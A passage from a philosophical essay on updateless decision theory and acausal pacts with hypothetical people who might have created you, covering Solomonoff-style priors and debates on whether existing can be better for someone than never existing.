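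Beauty now uses the self-indication assumption to give tails a probability of two thirds. As an evidential theorist, she also reasons that if the coin landed tails, she will accept on both days and win $12. The second bet therefore seems worth about $1.67, and she takes it. She ends up $2 poorer however the coin landed, because with heads she has won $17 and lost $19, and with tails she has lost $14 and won $12.

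DiGiovanni replies that if Beauty can commit herself on Sunday to taking only the first bet, she should. If she can't, then on waking she has only one decision left to make, and the second bet looks good given what she believes. He compares her to someone "born into" counterfactual mugging. One critic objects that Beauty counts the second awakening twice, once in her probabilities and again in her winnings. The critic compares this to mixing purple paint, where you can add the red before or after the blue, but doing both gives the wrong colour. DiGiovanni answers that he isn't trying to make purple, meaning he doesn't accept that a choice has to fit the policy that was best in advance.

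He also points out that people who don't update can fall short of the policy that was best by the prior. Suppose God offers everyone with a red jacket $5 if the coin landed heads, in return for $1 if it landed tails. A selfish person who still thinks the odds are even expects to gain $2, so she accepts. But before the toss, the policy of accepting gave her a 1 in 20 chance of winning $5 and a 1 in 2 chance of losing $1, an average loss of 25 cents. The result holds at least for people who, like the person choosing whether to create Bob, care only about themselves.

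A commenter on DiGiovanni's essay also objected that agents who foresee that their later selves will disagree with them have a reason to make those selves updateless, so in the long run nearly every agent will be updateless. It seemed strange to the commenter that almost nobody would update if updating were correct. DiGiovanni replied that those agents will have predecessors who committed them to a policy, and he has none.

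The commenter then imagined that you resolve to become updateless if philosophy ever convinces you, and to use the prior you have today. If you are later convinced, you might reflect that at fifteen you would have made the same resolution, with the prior you had then, if you had known about the subject. The commenter asked why you shouldn't correct this accident by acting as if you had made that resolution at fifteen. DiGiovanni thought there was nothing to correct, because not having made it would be a mistake only from the perspective of a hypothetical predecessor, which he doesn't share. Another reader asked whether you would want your ten-year-old self to have the power to settle your views for good.

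The further back in time you go, the less attractive your earlier prior becomes, but until you reach early childhood, there is at least someone who had it. To honour Bob's deal, you have to adopt a prior that you never had.

### The premise they don't share

In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni builds on Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, which treats you at different times as different decision-makers. Your earlier self can restrict your later self's options, but not merely by intending your later self to do something. DiGiovanni imagines that your mother finds you in the city with the driver from Parfit's hitchhiker. She values your survival as much as you do. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. Your mother has no reason to do it, and DiGiovanni thinks your later self is in the same position. A functional theorist would object that the driver's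 decision to rescue you depended on whether *you* would pay, not on anything your mother would do.

DiGiovanni accepts that it can be worth convincing yourself that updateless choice is rational, because of what you will gain later. But he doubts that this reason justifies everything people use it to justify. No earlier version of him "floated around in a void" before knowing whether he would exist. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* also bases these choices on your relation to an earlier self. It treats them as something like cooperation with your past self, a consideration it places outside decision theory. On that account, a deal about your own birth involves no past self to cooperate with.

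A committed updateless theorist needs none of this. She takes it as a basic principle that a decision should be the best one by some prior, whether or not anyone was ever in a position where that prior made sense. DiGiovanni calls this view Normative Updatelessness and admits he can't say that people who find it convincing are wrong. But he doesn't see why he should choose as if he were still ignorant, when the world in which the coin landed the other way doesn't exist.

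The two sides can agree about how much music there would be in each world, what each person knows, and which commitments would have been profitable to make, and when. They disagree about whether probabilities that nobody now holds should affect what you do now. When the updateless theorist says that her policy does better on average, she is counting worlds whose relevance is in dispute, while Armstrong leaves those worlds out when he says that honouring the deal brings no profit.

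*How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026), also by DiGiovanni, makes the related point that you can't choose a decision theory by asking which one performs best, because the theories disagree about what performing better means. He also warns against starting with a verdict and looking for a theory to fit it, like someone who feels that he should play a casino game and adjusts his estimate of the odds to justify playing. So it isn't enough for Armstrong's side to find Bob's pact absurd, or for the other side to feel sure that you should pay Omega.

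The updateless side has a reason that doesn't start from a verdict about what to do. If you are an algorithm, and not the human running it, then you didn't begin at your birth. The same algorithm could also run in Bob's world, so when you learn that it is running here, you learn about only one of the places where your decision applies. DiGiovanni thinks this view needs its own argument, since he seems to himself to be just a human. The view is also awkward for someone who wants to trade with Bob, because Bob is offering a life that the human, not the algorithm, would enjoy.

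Someone who can't decide between the two sides could still become updateless from now on, using her present beliefs as the prior. She would then pay Omega whenever a coin tossed after that point fell tails. But she would not create Bob, because her present beliefs already rule out the worlds where she was never born.

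## What "just as likely to have existed" could mean

Even if you accept the second premise and count the worlds where you were never born, you still have to decide how much weight to give them. The pact with Bob is worth making only when q(Y − X) is greater than pX, and nobody has yet said where q and p come from. One reader of the essay about Bob thought the trade was fair only if Bob was "just as likely to have existed" as his creator. The reader wondered whether the phrase "can be given any meaning", and then tried to give it one.

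In the reader's example, Prometheus draws up complete plans for two people, you and Bob, and flips a coin to decide which of you to create. He creates you, then lets you choose whether to create Bob as well. If the flip had gone the other way, Bob would have created you if and only if he thought you would create him.

The reader concludes that the thought experiment no longer needs Bob. Prometheus could say that he flipped heads and made you, that on tails he would have made you only if he expected you to give him $100, and that he would now like the $100. Apart from a sense of obligation, the reader could think of no reason to choose differently here than in "Pascal's mugging". The reader evidently meant counterfactual mugging, since Pascal's mugging is about a stranger who promises you something astronomically valuable that he almost certainly can't deliver. Prometheus's request is a counterfactual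 mugging in which the prize is existence instead of $10,000.

The two plans fill several gaps in the original story. The coin makes Bob a counterfactual person, whereas before he was only hypothetical. Bob could also study the plan for you and so predict what you would do without meeting you.

But taking Bob out of the story changes how much you give up. If Prometheus makes you on tails, you pay nothing, whereas if Bob makes you, you have to live with him. Let C be how much you lose by paying Prometheus. Paying is worth (Y − C)/2 + Y/2 on average and refusing is worth Y/2, so you should pay whenever C is less than Y. But you should create Bob only if X is less than half of Y. If Y is 10 and C and X are both 6, paying Prometheus gets you 7 on average and refusing gets you 5, but creating Bob gets you only 4.

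### Chances, worlds and ignorance

On the clearest reading, "just as likely to have existed" means that a known process, such as a coin toss, chose between two people and had the same physical chance of choosing either. The process determines that chance, and both people can agree on it because either of them could inspect the coin. But an equal chance of existing doesn't guarantee that p equals q, because p and q include only worlds where the person who exists alone can create the other. If Prometheus would always give you that choice but would have given it to Bob only one time in ten, q is a tenth of p, and the pact requires Y > 11X.

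Ordinary births are more complicated because many different children could have been born. If your parents tossed a coin to decide whether to wait a year, they had about a half chance of having some other child, but only a minute chance of having any particular child, including you. You and a given sibling may therefore still have been about equally likely to exist. But you don't know which sibling you would be trading with, or what that person would have done.

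The coin in *Counterfactual Mugging* is deterministic, so in a sense it was always going to land tails, and "a half" describes what someone who didn't know the details should have expected. Prometheus was in that position before he tossed the coin in the example with two plans, but the original Bob's case involved no coin toss.

You could instead say that Bob is as likely as you if he exists alone in as many worlds of a multiverse as you do. If there are finitely many worlds, you can count them. If there are infinitely many, you need a rule for weighting them, because the proportions can depend on the order in which you count. For example, odd and even numbers seem equally common if you list the whole numbers in their usual order, but odd numbers seem twice as common if you list two of them for every even one, even though both lists contain the same numbers. The many-worlds interpretation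 of quantum mechanics has a weighting rule for its branches, though philosophers dispute why anyone should treat those weights as probabilities. If Bob lives in one of the branches, you and he could both use the rule. But then he is real, and trading with him is the ordinary acausal trade with a distant stranger that Lumifer was willing to accept.

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai considers four readings of the weights on possible worlds. Perhaps only one world is real, and the weights are your beliefs about which one. Perhaps all of them are real, and the weights are your beliefs about which one you are in. Perhaps some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each one is. Or perhaps all are real, and the weights measure how much you care about each. Dai finds the weights arbitrary on all four readings, because a prior is supposed to represent total ignorance,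 yet there seems to be no way to write one down without putting some information into it. He leans towards the fourth reading because people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

On that reading, no fact about Bob could make him as likely as you. The ratio of q to p is only a measure of how much you care about what happens to you in his worlds compared with yours, and Bob can't show that you have got it wrong. A reader of Dai's essay asked why, in that case, he shouldn't care only about worlds where everything works out to his liking. Dai asked whether the reader would really start putting all his money into lottery tickets, and suggested that he already cared more about simple worlds. The reader thought this was a good point, but Dai's reply doesn't help with Bob, because how people spend their money reveals very little about how much they care about worlds where they were never born.

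The economist Robin Hanson rejects this way of thinking about priors. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, he argues that calling an event unlikely is different from calling its consequences unimportant, so we aren't free to vary probabilities the way we vary our tastes.

You might also call Bob as likely as yourself because you see no reason why either of you should be likelier. The ratio of q to p then depends on how you divide up the possibilities. If they are "you" and "Bob", q equals p. If they are "you", "left-handed Bob" and "right-handed Bob", q is twice p. Let Y be 10 and X be 6. Under the first division you should refuse, because you would gain 4 in Bob's world and lose 6 in yours. Under the second you should create him, because Bob's world has twice the weight, which raises the gain to 8 against the same loss of 6. Bob could just as easily count you twice, so you would agree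 on the ratio only if you happened to divide the possibilities the same way. This sense applies to Bob as he first appears in the story, but it applies equally to anyone else you invent.

### Counting bits

Description length is meant to provide a less arbitrary rule for people like Bob, whose existence didn't depend on a coin toss. The description length K of a thing is the number of bits in the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine, a computer that can run any program, print a full description of it. If you toss a coin to choose each bit of a program, the chance of getting a particular n-bit program is 2⁻ⁿ.

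*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) explains the prior that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff built on this idea. The weight of an output is the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over all the minimal programs that produce it, where n is the length of each program. In Python, for example, a two-line program can print zeros forever, but printing ten zeros and then ones forever takes a longer program. Someone who has seen ten zeros and measures length in Python should therefore expect another zero. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes that the weight of a finite description is 2⁻ᴷ to within a constant factor.

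Suppose that specifying Bob takes k more bits than specifying you. Then q/p = 2⁻ᵏ, and the condition for the pact becomes

Y > (1 + 2ᵏ)X.

The table shows how quickly this becomes demanding. The last column gives the most you could lose because of Bob if your life without him would last eighty equally good years.

| Extra bits for Bob (k) | Y must exceed | Most that Bob can cost you |
|---|---|---|
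| 0 | 2X | 40 years |
| 3 | 9X | about 9 years |
| 10 | 1,025X | about a month |
| 20 | 1,048,577X | about 40 minutes |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion X | about 2 seconds |

In the usual encoding, a letter of plain text takes eight bits, so Bob's name takes 24. If the longer program had to add only his name, you would have to spend less than two and a half minutes on him.

### Whether Bob's description contains yours

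The readers who thought that a full description of Bob has to contain one of you would make k enormous. Their reason was that Bob would create you in particular, after working out what you would do. If a short program can extract your description from his, then up to a small correction

K(Bob) = K(you) + K(Bob given you),

where the last term is the number of bits needed to describe Bob to someone who already has your description. That term is k. Even if it were only 1,000 bits, q would be about 10⁻³⁰¹ times p. The reader who proposed the two plans was glad of this, because it meant that we didn't have to fill the universe with people who would have created us.

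Someone else replied that the argument also works in reverse. If Bob is completely specified, your world has to contain his description too, since otherwise the machine couldn't create him. Each world then contains one of you and a plan for the other, and neither world is obviously longer to describe. In the two-plans example, one program could generate everything up to the coin toss, and a single bit would then specify which way the coin fell, so k is zero. This seems to be a good reply to the argument as it stands, because the argument compares the lengths of two people's descriptions, but p and q are weights of worlds.

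The reply assumes that Bob has a machine like yours, which he may not. But if he does, he may not have to keep your description in his head. The reader with the two plans accepted this and thought it made the case less clear, but still not a fair trade, because Bob has to respond to the machine in a fairly unusual way. If one person in eight would respond as he does, this adds three bits, and you need Y > 9X. If one person in a thousand would, it adds about ten bits. Nothing similar is added for you, since p includes your worlds whatever you would do in them.

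You can also make Bob's description shorter by making it vaguer. "A jerk who would create me on these terms" fits many possible people, so your decision is about all of them, and their weights add up. If 1,024 of them each take ten more bits to describe than you do, together they weigh as much as you. The person who suggested this didn't think it settled the question, because some kinds of Bob would offer better terms than others, and it wasn't clear whether even the favourable kinds combined would be likelier than you.

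The terms these people would accept also matter. Suppose each of the 1,024 jerks would create you only if you would create *him*. You would have to create all of them, so if their effects on you add up, you lose X 1,024 times over in your own worlds. Each bargain is then as bad as before and needs Y > 1,025X. If each jerk would instead be satisfied as long as you created any one jerk of this kind, you lose X only once, and Y > 2X is enough.

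A more general argument suggests that large groups have short descriptions. *The Mathematical Universe* (2007), by the physicist Max Tegmark, points out that a trivial program can list all the integers, whereas specifying a typical integer n takes about log₂ n bits. Similarly, *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* notes that a very short algorithm can run every computable universe, though most individual universes have very long descriptions. A complete list of possible people includes both you and Bob, but picking out either of you takes further bits. A short program for the whole list therefore doesn't show that Bob has as much weight as you do.

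### Anti-Bob

Now bring back Anti-Bob, who would create you only if you would *not* create Bob. Let a be the weight of the worlds that start with only Anti-Bob, and suppose he is just as unpleasant to live with. Refusing to create Bob now gets you a life in Anti-Bob's worlds, so the pact pays only when

(q − a)(Y − X) > pX.

If a equals q, Bob and Anti-Bob cancel, and you are left with only what you lose by creating Bob. Anyone who gives Bob the same weight as herself because she has no reason to do otherwise presumably has to give Anti-Bob that weight too, and so should always refuse. If the weights come from description lengths, Bob and Anti-Bob needn't cancel. If Anti-Bob takes one more bit to describe than Bob, he removes half of what you gain from the pact, and if he takes ten more, he removes about a thousandth. When Y is 10, X is 3 and p equals q, one extra bit is just enough to make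 the pact worthwhile, since you gain 3.5 and lose 3.

Anti-Bob seems to take more bits to specify than Bob if you define him by what he thinks of Bob. But if Bob can be any jerk who would make the deal, Anti-Bob can be anyone who likes to create people who refuse to create jerks, which doesn't seem a much stranger preference than Bob's.

Bob gets a life out of the pact, so if he makes decisions as you do, his conduct may follow from a general rule about accepting good bargains. Anti-Bob gains nothing from your refusal, so his description has to include whatever makes him care about it. This is a reason to think that a is smaller than q, but it doesn't show by how much.

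The reader who invented Anti-Bob also had him threaten to create you and torture you for eternity if you would create Bob. This resembles Pascal's mugging. With Y at 10, X at 3 and equal weights for you and Bob, creating Bob puts you 4 ahead. If Anti-Bob has a millionth of that weight, the torture wipes out your gain once it is about 400,000 times as bad as your life is good, which an eternity of torture might well be. Someone replied that Bob would have to worry about an Anti-You who threatened to torture *him* for creating you. You could also imagine a being who tortures people for refusing to create Bob. The decision would then depend on which of these torturers has slightly more weight, and nobody knows how to work that out.

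### Which language, and whose prior

k depends on the programming language as well as on you and Bob. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the usual reassurance, the invariance theorem. For any two suitable languages, such as Lisp and Python, the description lengths they give for the same thing differ by at most a constant, which doesn't depend on the thing described. The constant may be large, but it hardly matters for sufficiently long strings.

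The choice of language matters a great deal for a pact between two particular people. Even if the lengths of descriptions in two languages never differ by more than 100 bits, one language could make your description 100 bits shorter than the other does and Bob's 100 bits longer. That would change k by 200 and the ratio of q to p by a factor of about 10⁶⁰. We can also choose languages that make this limit as large as we like. Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction* that if you fix a sequence and then choose two of these priors, the ratio between the probabilities they give it "can be literally anything". Bob would be far more likely than you in a language with a one-symbol command for him and no short way to describe you.

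The choice of description language is a smaller problem for prediction than for deciding whether to create Bob for updateless reasons. As Neth explains, Solomonoff priors based on different languages converge as more data come in, so a bad choice of language matters less and less. But someone who creates Bob for updateless reasons relies on the prior alone. She sets aside all her data, including the fact that she exists, so the priors can't converge.

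The choice of language can matter just as much for agents that learn. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) discusses AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a Solomonoff prior to choose actions. When you use such a prior to predict a computable sequence, changing the machine that defines the prior's language changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant. There can be no such guarantee for AIXI, and a badly chosen machine can have drastic consequences.

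You could insist on a natural language and rule out any machine that takes a long program to simulate on a standard one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that you would then have to choose the standard machine. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) suggests asking for a natural way of encoding programs instead, which amounts to the same choice but may be easier to defend. Bob might still consider a different language natural, such as one with a short word for himself.

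Even if you agreed on a language, neither of you would know what k is. If you write a program that prints a description of Bob, the program's length is an upper bound on the number of bits the description takes, but there is no general method for showing that no shorter program exists. The Solomonoff prior is uncomputable. Computable priors can approximate it, but Neth shows that these approximations don't always converge with one another, so two people who each used a sensible approximation could go on disagreeing.

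You and Bob can't settle the question by talking to each other, either. *Who's afraid of acausal trades* argues that the partners in such a trade know only what they can deduce about each other from their general picture of the world, and that each has more possible partners than there are atoms in the visible universe. The pre-existence deals that Armstrong criticises rely on a "universal prior of possible agent values", so every partner would have to arrive at that prior independently.

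If you and your partner don't share a prior, the pact can fail in two ways. If each of you thinks your own worlds have nine times the weight of the other's, you will each refuse any partner who would spoil more than a tenth of your life, and you will miss bargains that would look good to both of you at equal weights. Now suppose each of you thinks the *other's* worlds have nine times the weight, and that living together would reduce both your lives from 10 to 2. Refusing seems to be worth 1 on average and joining 2, so you both join, and whichever of you exists first gets 2 instead of 10. With a shared prior, you couldn't both have thought this was a good deal.

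In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Hanson (2006) offers a reason to expect a shared prior. He argues that people who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same ones. He imagines that each person has a pre-prior, a set of beliefs about how people come to have their priors. A person is pre-rational if her prior is what she would get by updating her pre-prior on which priors everyone, including her, received. It follows that if an event would be just as likely had two people swapped priors, both priors must give it the same probability.

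Hanson's example is two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. If they are pre-rational, neither can think that, whatever the size of the universe, nature was just as likely to have given them each other's priors. Each has to believe that her own prior came from a process that was better at tracking the truth. They can't believe this if their priors differ because of ordinary genetic inheritance, since genes for optimism or pessimism don't depend on how big the universe is.

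This might work for the two plans. Suppose Prometheus wrote a different prior into each plan, and who got which prior had nothing to do with how his coin behaves. Then you have no reason to trust your prior about the coin more than Bob's, and by Hanson's argument the two priors should be the same. But in Hanson's model everyone exists in every possible state and always has some prior, so someone would need to extend the model to people who might never exist.

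Hanson's condition is also open to dispute. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* describes it as treating the details of your own creation like an update, and calls the argument worth careful consideration but "not clearly right". You might believe that if you had been born in the Dark Ages, you would have had much sillier priors and would simply have been mistaken. That belief seems reasonable, but it violates the condition.

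The argument doesn't apply to Bob as he is first described, because he has no origin for the two of you to agree about. You could invent one, but you could then choose any ratio of q to p you liked.

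## When being created counts as a benefit

Even if you and Bob agreed on the weights of your worlds, you would still need a value for the worlds in which you never exist. The calculations so far set that value at zero. With Y at 10 and X at 3, Bob's world is worth 7 to you if he creates you and 0 if he doesn't, so being created looks like a gain of 7.

This gain could be any of three things. Existing may be better for you than never having existed, a view called comparativism about existence. Or a good life may be good for you without being better for you than the alternative, because if you had never existed, you would have had no level of well-being to compare it with. Or you may just prefer worlds that contain you, whether or not living in them benefits you. Someone could accept one of these and reject the others. For example, you could prefer worlds that contain you while believing that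 nobody benefits from being born, or lack that preference while believing that your life has greatly benefited you.

Setting the value of your absence at 0 also needs a justification. Y measures how far your life is above the point where it would be only just worth living, so a 0 on the same scale means that your absence is exactly as good for you as a life barely worth living. The location of zero is otherwise arbitrary, because adding the same number to the value of every outcome doesn't change which policy has the highest expected utility.

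### Nobody to be worse off

The best-known argument against comparativism comes from John Broome. Suppose it is better for Peggy, who is happy, that she lives than that she never lived. Then it would have been worse for her if she had never lived. But in that case, Broome writes, "there would have been no her for it to be worse for" (quoted in Pummer, *The Worseness of Nonexistence*). People who never exist have no level of well-being, not even a low one, and no relations to anything. So if Bob leaves you out of his world, nobody in that world is deprived of the 7.

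Hilary Greaves and John Cusbert argue in *Comparing Existence and Non-Existence* (2022) that this reasoning proves too much. It assumes that nothing can be better for a person unless she exists. It also assumes that if one world is better for her than another, this would be true whichever of the two were actual. Suppose Connie doesn't exist, but would have had a life worth 20 in one possible world and 10 in another. Both sides of the debate want to say that the first world is better for her. On Broome's first assumption it isn't, because she doesn't exist. The second assumption then implies that it isn't better for her in the worlds where she does exist either. The same would apply to anyone who might not have existed, so no world would be better than any other for any of us. That is absurd, so at least one of the assumptions must be false, whether or not comparativism is true.

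You could deny that the comparison is the same whichever world is actual. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz defend such a view in *Better to be than not to be?*. On their view, since Peggy exists, it is better for her that she does, but if she had never existed, her non-existence would not have been worse for her. They rely on a fitting-attitudes analysis of value, according to which one thing is better for you than another if it is fitting to prefer it for your sake. *Glad to be alive* (2023) also defends comparisons for people who exist. It argues that comparisons become ambiguous when each alternative has its own standard of comparison, and that non-existence has no such standard.

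Bob's pact seems to need only this restricted view. You calculate in a world where you exist, and Bob calculates in a world where he exists. Each of you can say that being created in the other's world would be better for you, without having to say that the other is worse off for never having lived.

Greaves and Cusbert prefer to give up the other assumption. They hold that some things are true of people in worlds where they don't exist. For example, if Tom had never been born, his friend Ameena's house would have been free of Tom. They also imagine a father who tells his daughter that beans are good for her, though she has never eaten any and never will. He means that her health would improve if she ate them. Similarly, they suggest that when we call one world better for you than another, we are comparing two ways things could go for you, which they call lives. Never being born is one of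 these, which they call a null life. Because the comparison is between lives, it can be true even if you don't exist in both worlds.

This makes comparativism coherent, but to know whether it's true we still have to decide whether a null life ranks below a good life, ranks above it, or can't be ranked against it. Greaves and Cusbert think this is a question about value that metaphysics can't settle, so their reply defends the fourth premise against Broome without giving us a reason to believe it.

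Comparativism also makes it harder to avoid what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a small and very happy one. Take a small world of very happy people and add a huge number whose lives are barely worth living. If existing is better for the newcomers and the change is no worse for anyone else, the larger world seems better. A third world, with as many people as the second, a slightly higher average and perfect equality, seems better still. So the third world, where every life is barely worth living, is better than the first. Greaves and Cusbert point out that comparativism makes this conclusion less repugnant, since the small world would be worse for all the people it leaves out. You could take that as a reason to accept the conclusion or to doubt comparativism.

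### People who are only possible

The philosopher Ingmar Persson makes a stronger claim than the pact requires. He thinks there are merely possible people, who never exist, and that never existing is worse for them than having a good life. He argues that nothing is good or bad for someone who never exists, and that having nothing good or bad is worse than having a life that is good overall.

Bykvist and Campbell (2020), in *Persson's Merely Possible Persons*, reply that having a neutral value is different from having no value. Ice at 0°C has a temperature, so you can compare it with a cup of tea. The number seven is neither hot nor cold, but it isn't colder than the tea, because it has no temperature. Persson's argument requires never existing to have a neutral value, but so far he has only shown that it might have no value. The same objection applies to the zero in Bob's table.

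Bykvist and Campbell also doubt that there are any merely possible people. The pope could have two children one day, but it doesn't follow that there are now two possible children of the pope. They consider Tommy, a child with a painful condition whose whole life is miserable. On Persson's view, never existing would have been better for Tommy because things would have been neutral for some merely possible being. If that being would have been Tommy, then something without a body or location could have had both, which Bykvist and Campbell find hard to believe. If it would not have been Tommy, we have learned nothing about how things would have been for him. They report that in conversation Persson seemed to accept that the being isn't Tommy, and compared merely possible people to properties that real people instantiate. They think it makes no sense for things to be neutral for something like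 a property.

Persson also appeals to infants born without the capacity for consciousness. Nothing is good or bad for such an infant, Persson argues, yet it would be better off conscious and happy, and the same could be said of someone who never exists. Bykvist and Campbell answer that the infant is at least a living animal. They add that if you are essentially a being with a capacity for consciousness, giving the infant a working brain would bring somebody new into existence rather than benefit the infant.

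### Dying after one second

Pummer argues for comparativism by comparing dying with never existing. Jane steps in front of a bus and loses eighty good years. Lucy never exists, but would have had eighty good years if a certain couple had conceived a child at a particular moment. Most people think Jane's death is bad for her, but many deny that anything bad has happened to Lucy.

To narrow the gap, Pummer supposes that being a person consists only in having enough of some property, perhaps a psychological capacity. In one case, a thing has just enough of the property for one second before something destroys it. In another, it has very slightly too little for one second and is then destroyed too. In either case, it would have lived eighty good years as Lucy if it had survived. If death is bad because it deprives us of good life, the first case includes a loss of eighty years, but if comparativism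 is false, the second includes no loss to anyone. If Lucy would have lived 1,080 years instead, the difference in value grows enormously while the physical difference stays tiny. Pummer finds this implausible and concludes that never existing is worse for Lucy too. This goes further than Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, because in the second case Lucy never exists.

Pummer admits that not everyone shares the intuition. You could object that the boundary of personhood is vague, so it may be indeterminate whether the thing was ever a person. But then it would be indeterminate whether a tiny physical difference made an enormous difference in value, which Pummer thinks is about as bad.

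Jeff McMahan also thinks the two cases hardly differ, but he thinks Lucy's death would be a trivial loss, whereas Pummer thinks her absence would be a great one. According to McMahan, in *It Might Have Been!*, how strong your interest in your future is depends on how good that future would be and on how closely you are connected to the person who would live it, through things like memories, character and desires. A mind that has only just begun has almost no such connections, so it loses very little by dying, and dying immediately after it begins to exist is much the same as never existing.

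Pummer and McMahan disagree about whether weak connections to your later self reduce what you lose by dying. Pummer thinks that Jane's death would deprive her of eighty good years even if she wouldn't be closely connected to her later self. McMahan thinks weak connections do reduce the loss, by an amount that depends on how weak they are. He allows that mere continuity of consciousness may count for something. If it counts for a thousandth as much as an ordinary adult's connection to her future, then losing 80,000 good years after one second of life would be as bad as an adult's losing eighty. The loss would stay trivial for any length of life only if the connection counted for nothing.

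McMahan's view also helps explain why many people dread dying but don't mind that they might never have lived. Death takes away a future you have a stake in, but before you existed you had no stake in anything. Pummer mentions the philosopher Ralf Bader's suggestion that people who say they are glad to exist may really be glad that they didn't die much earlier. If Bader is right, strong feelings about being alive are poor evidence of how much you should give up to have been created.

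### The life you would have had instead

The Roman poet Lucretius asked why we fear the time after our deaths when we don't mind the time before our births. If death is bad because it deprives you of good life, then for someone with a fixed date of death, being born late should be bad too. McMahan replies that if you had begun to exist much earlier, your whole life would have been different and would have lacked almost everything you now care about.

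McMahan gives the example of a young philosopher who applies for two jobs. She would have a better life in the more prestigious department, but it turns her down and she takes the other job. For a while she regrets this, and she is right to. Then she falls in love with a colleague and they have a child. The other life would still have been better, but she can now rationally be glad that she didn't have it, because her partner and child would not have been in it. He concludes that the mere fact that a possible life would have been yours doesn't determine how much you should care about it.

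The life Bob offers differs from yours much more than the philosopher's life differs from the one she missed. In his world, you would have no parents, or none who had you in the usual way. You would probably never meet your friends, and you would have to tolerate Bob. Admittedly, McMahan's philosopher compares another life with the one she has, whereas Bob would otherwise not create you, so you wouldn't be giving up your friends by accepting. But your friends are a large part of what makes your life precious to you, and they give you no reason to want a life without them. You could care far more about one life than another even if both were worth 7 to whoever lived them.

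### Good for you without being better

Pummer names McMahan as one of several philosophers who hold that a good life would have been good for Lucy, even though never existing isn't worse for her. This position lies between comparativism and the view that being created is no benefit at all. On this view, the benefit of being created is non-comparative, unlike a £1,000 inheritance, which makes you richer than you would have been. If someone creates you, you get everything that is good in your life, but you aren't better off than you would have been, because otherwise you wouldn't have existed to be well or badly off.

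Persson denies that a benefit like this can be a reason to create anyone. Suppose you can either create Ann, who would be happy, or do something for Ben, who already exists. Whichever you choose, you will have done the most good for the people who count, because if you help Ben, Ann never exists and so isn't one of them. Any reason you had to create her therefore disappears if you don't act on it. Bykvist and Campbell answer that Ann doesn't have to exist for you to have a reason to create her. It is enough that she would have a good life if you did, which is true whatever you do.

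Persson also argues that giving someone a non-comparative benefit might prevent her from getting a larger one, so you have to compare outcomes before you know whether you have a reason to give it. Bykvist and Campbell agree that you have no reason to give a smaller benefit *rather than* a larger one. But you can still have a reason to give it rather than nothing, and creating someone with a good life gives her something where there would otherwise have been nothing.

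Non-comparative benefits can reproduce the original result of Bob's pact. Add up the good that each policy would do you in all the worlds. Creating Bob does you p(Y − X) of good in your own worlds and q(Y − X) in his. Refusing does you pY in your own worlds, and there is nothing to add for his. The pact therefore does you more good when

q(Y − X) > pX,

the same condition as before. You don't need to give your absence a value, because you only count the good that people get.

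But someone who reasons this way has to explain why the two sides of the inequality should count equally. The X on the right is an ordinary loss, since Bob would make your life worse than it would otherwise have been, while the gain on the left is a benefit that nobody would have missed. Pummer expects that people who care especially about whether outcomes are better or worse for someone will give less weight to what is merely good for someone. If you multiply non-comparative benefits by a fraction w, the pact is worthwhile when wq(Y − X) > pX. If Y is 10, X is 3 and p equals q, w has to be more than 3/7.

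### How much you mind your own absence

A trade may need neither kind of benefit. To calculate expected utility, you only need to know how strongly the agent prefers some outcomes to others, so it could be enough that she prefers worlds that contain her, as HonoreDB does.

But people differ a great deal in how much they mind the thought of never having existed. Let N be the value you give to Bob's world if you are absent from it. The pact is then worthwhile when

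q(Y − X − N) > pX.

Suppose that if Bob doesn't create you, he will create Clara, whose life would be worth 8. You don't mind whether you or Clara lives, as long as the one who lives has a good life, so you set N at 8. The table compares this attitude with some others, for Y at 10, X at 3 and equal weights.

| Value you give your own absence (N) | Average if you create Bob | Average if you refuse |
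|---|---|---|
| −8 | 7 | 1 |
| 0 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 8 | 7 | 9 |

You should create Bob when N is 0 and refuse when N is 8, and it makes no difference when N is 4. Bob, the machine and your own life are the same in every row. When N is 8, no change in the weights can make the pact worthwhile, because you would prefer Bob's world to contain Clara at 8 rather than you at 7. For the pact to be worthwhile at equal weights, creating Bob would have to make you worse off by less than 1.

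Someone completely impartial would also count Bob's happiness, and she might create him for his own sake. But she would do this even if he would never have created her. He can't get anything from her by offering to create her, unless her life would be better than whatever would happen without it.

At the other extreme, someone might be so horrified at the thought of never existing that she sets N at −20. At equal weights, she should create Bob as long as doing so lowers the value of her life by less than 15, even though this could leave her with a life worth almost −5 in both sorts of world. That life would be bad for her, but she would still be getting what she wants. Schwarz's Procreation case relies on a milder preference of this kind, because the people in it would rather be miserable than never have lived.

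The value you give your absence, N, affects whether to comply with Prometheus's demand in the same way. You should comply when the loss, C, is less than (V − N)(2a − 1)/a. If V is 10 and he is right 90% of the time (a = 0.9), you should accept a loss of up to about 8.9 when N is 0, but only about 1.8 when N is 8.

Decision theory doesn't determine what N should be. But a strong preference for worlds that contain *you* seems to fit badly with the updateless reasoning that the pact requires. An updateless chooser with this preference ignores her own existence, yet still favours one possible person over all the others, presumably because she is that person. If Clara had existed instead, she would have favoured worlds that contained Clara. You can consistently ignore your existence when you assign probabilities and still let it shape what you want. But if you find it natural to forget who you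 are when assigning probabilities, you may also find it natural when deciding what you want, and then you have much less to gain from Bob.

### Gifts and payments

Even if comparativism is true and being created is the greatest benefit you will ever receive, it is your creator's side of a trade only if they would have withheld it from someone who wouldn't comply. Without that condition, even a benefit this large doesn't create a debt. If Bob would create you whatever you did, you gain nothing by creating him, whether the life he gives you is worth 7 or 7,000.

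The good in Bob's life doesn't make creating him a repayment either. If Bykvist and Campbell are right, you have some reason to create Bob because he would have a good life. But you would have the same reason even if he would never have created you, and the same reason to create any stranger who would be just as happy. If the stranger were better company, you should use the machine to create the stranger instead of Bob.

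### Lives not worth living

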